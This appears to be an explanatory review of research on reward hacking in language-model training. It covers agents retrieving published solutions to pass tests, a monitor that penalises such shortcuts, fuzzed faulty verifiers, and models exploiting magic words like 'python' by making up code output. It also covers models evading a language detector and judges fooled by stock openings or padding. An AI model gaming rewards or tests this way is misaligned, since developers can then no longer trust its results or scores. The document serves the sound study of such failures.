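Tests usually check only the finished code, so they cannot distinguish a fix the agent worked out from one it copied. In the Qwen Team's training data, agents retrieved a published solution in 4 per cent of attempts. Of these, 72 per cent passed the tests, compared with 60 per cent of all attempts.

The team added a monitor that reviews the agent's commands and network use and penalises suspicious behaviour. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed using such behaviour fell from 28.6 to 0.6 per cent, and the share that passed without it rose from 40.2 to 60.5 per cent. However, the team used the same monitor to penalise the behaviour and to measure it, so these figures would leave out any shortcut that the monitor failed to recognise.

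For tasks that tests cannot capture, developers can have a language model grade the output against a rubric, a list of criteria it checks one by one. When the Qwen Team trained a model to build web pages, using a judge that received only code and screenshots led the model to write longer and longer code. Using a judge that received recordings of the page in use avoided this problem and produced better results.

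The judge's written instructions can also fail. When the team had an agent grade whole software projects, the agent sometimes repaired the code before grading it. Over four versions of the instructions, its accuracy at picking the best of several projects rose from 58 to 67 per cent. A fifth version with more detailed rules lowered it to 60 per cent.

### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Developers can look for faults in a verifier before any training. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, does this by fuzzing, which means running a program on many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote a faulty verifier and a strict one for each of three kinds of task:

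- Maths: the faulty verifier accepts a response if the first number in it is the right answer, whatever the final answer is.
- Tool calls: it checks that a structured request has the required fields but ignores their values.
- Code: it runs only the tests that the model can see, and also accepts a program that merely prints the expected result.

A generator then produces responses with known errors, such as two contradictory answers or a program that works only on the visible tests. Both verifiers grade every response. If the faulty verifier accepts a response that the strict one rejects, the developer has found a likely bug.

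| Task | Wrong responses per run | Share the faulty verifier accepted | Most effective single repair | Share accepted before and after that repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 120 | 83.2% | Require a marked final answer | 83.3% → 23.3% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | Check the values in the request | 74.8% → 37.4% |
| Code | 100 | 55.7% | Ignore printed text | 55.0% → 26.0% |

The strict verifiers accepted none of these wrong responses.

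Ray also had a simple learning program choose among response templates, guided only by the reward. With the faulty maths verifier, the program's average reward reached 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 17 per cent of its responses. Random search found a rewarded wrong answer within two tries in 94 of 100 maths trials, and within four tries in all 100.

The rates in the table describe bugs that Ray planted, so they don't show how faulty verifiers usually are. Ray also did not train a language model. In a more informative test of existing software, the open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong maths responses. All ten mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, so they are wrong only if the instruction required a marked answer. A stricter checker rejected all 60 and accepted all 40 right responses, but it could parse only 76 per cent of the responses,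 compared with 90 per cent for math-verify.

Comparing two verifiers also cannot reveal a mistake that they share. In the duplicates example, a stricter set of tests would expose the neighbour program. But if both sets required the original order, comparing them would not reveal that they reject a valid sorting program.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn

No verifier is perfect, so it matters how much error training can tolerate. Let p be the chance that a wrong response earns reward (a false positive) and n the chance that a right one does not (a false negative). If the errors are random, a policy that is right a fraction q of the time has an expected reward of

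p + (1 − p − n)q

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest, and that it randomly accepts a wrong answer with probability p and rejects a correct one with probability n. A policy that answers correctly with probability q then earns an average reward of p + (1 − p − n)q, which is 0.2 + 0.6q when p and n are both 0.2. As long as p + n is less than 1, more accurate policies earn more on average, so the verifier ranks policies as a perfect one would. If the user wants accuracy, these random errors leave the encoding faithful and only make it harder to learn from. If p + n = 1, the reward carries no information about accuracy, and if p + n is greater than 1, wrong answers earn more on average than correct ones.

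Experiments mostly agree with this formula. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which a model reached 72 per cent on a maths test even though the verifier reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 76 per cent. But a different model collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30 per cent, so the formula does not guarantee stable training.

Errors that follow a pattern can do more damage. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models for 500 steps on sums with decimals. They planted errors in a verifier that was otherwise exact:

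| Error in the verifier | Effect on the model's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

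According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6 per cent with a correct verifier, 64.3 per cent with the "Certainly" error and 0.6 per cent with the "python" error. Under either error, a model that always includes the word gets full reward whether its sums are right or wrong. Every response in a group then gets a reward of 1, so all the advantages are zero and learning stops.

The words "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because they came with different behaviour. A model that began with "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum properly. To include "python", the model wrote imitation code and made up the code's output, so training rewarded a habit that produced wrong answers. The effect also depended on how common the behaviour was before training. Rare habits that went with wrong answers tended to disappear.

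The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of final accuracy. When Egashira and colleagues limited the accepted wrong answers to one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer errors at first, but final accuracy was lower. They suggest that the one-sided range taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

False negatives were less harmful to accuracy, but they could still change how a model behaved. One verifier rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that made the detector misclassify its answers. Both learned to do the sums, so the study counts this as a delay in learning, but a user who wanted a readable answer in English would call it a failure.

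### Leaky tests and cheap judges

Test suites in actual use contain accidental errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a small coding model on 250 tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One version learned from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a replacement set of about 105 per task. After 400 steps, the version with the original tests had received 8.4 percentage points more reward in training. On unseen tasks, it was only 0.2 points behind, and the statistical analysis indicated that the true gap was unlikely to exceed about 0.75 points.

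The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger set of tests. Zhang examined all of them and found that 48 per cent were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the extra tests. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set did not grow during training, nor did it grow in 800-step runs with two other models. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and Zhang found no trick that worked across tasks.

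Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, studied rubric judges on medical, legal and financial questions. They trained models with up to 12 judges and had three leading language models grade the results. On average, using Gemma 4 26B as the judge led to scores only 1 point below those from the best judge in each comparison. Gemma cost about 99 per cent less than the leading models used for the final grading.

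A judge's agreement with the leading models did not reliably predict how well a model trained with that judge would perform. On one set of medical questions, the judge GPT oss 20B agreed with the leading models more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained with it scored 0.37, while the model trained with Grok scored 0.46.

The paper's title overstates its results. An even cheaper judge led to a loss of 6 points on the same medical questions. With Qwen3 8B as the judge, training lowered a model's score on the hard medical questions from 0.16 to 0.08. After training with a very weak judge, LFM2 24B, the smallest model wrote responses of about one token.

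### What separates the results

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they examined different errors over different lengths of training:

| Study | Errors in the reward | Training steps | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | Planted, some easy to trigger in every response | 500 | Delay, plateau or collapse |
| Zhang | Natural gaps in tests, different for each task | 400–800 | Higher reward, little change on unseen tasks |
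| Plesner and colleagues | Natural errors of rubric judges | About 50–100 | Several cheap judges close to the best, a few harmful |

The main difference is whether a model can find one behaviour that earns undeserved reward almost every time. A magic word works on every question, whereas a missing test in MBPP rewards particular mistakes on one task, so exploiting it teaches the model little that earns reward on other tasks. Errors in a rubric judge may also be spread over many criteria, and a mistake about one criterion changes only part of the score.

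But certain phrases can fool real judges too. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge so easily fooled by certain openings that 94 per cent of the trained model's responses became just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses.

Plesner and colleagues stopped training after about 50 or 100 steps and did not test specifically for this kind of exploitation. In their legal and financial runs, responses grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit. The added length could be useful detail or padding that judges score highly. The leading models that graded the results may favor the same features as the training judges, so their grades might not reveal padding. These experiments are stronger evidence for choosing a cheap judge over an expensive one than for ignoring a judge's errors.

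Longer training is dangerous mainly when the model has something to exploit. In the experiment where the verifier accepted roughly right answers, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, while Zhang saw no growth in exploitation over 800 steps. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and worked on short tasks, so a larger model might find tricks that these did not.

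Some of the damage can be predicted before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per task and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the larger set. The resulting ranking of tasks closely matched where undeserved reward appeared in training (correlation 0.80). Egashira and colleagues also tried using an exact verifier for some training steps. Using it for one step in ten prevented most of the loss from the "Certainly" error, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for one step in two.
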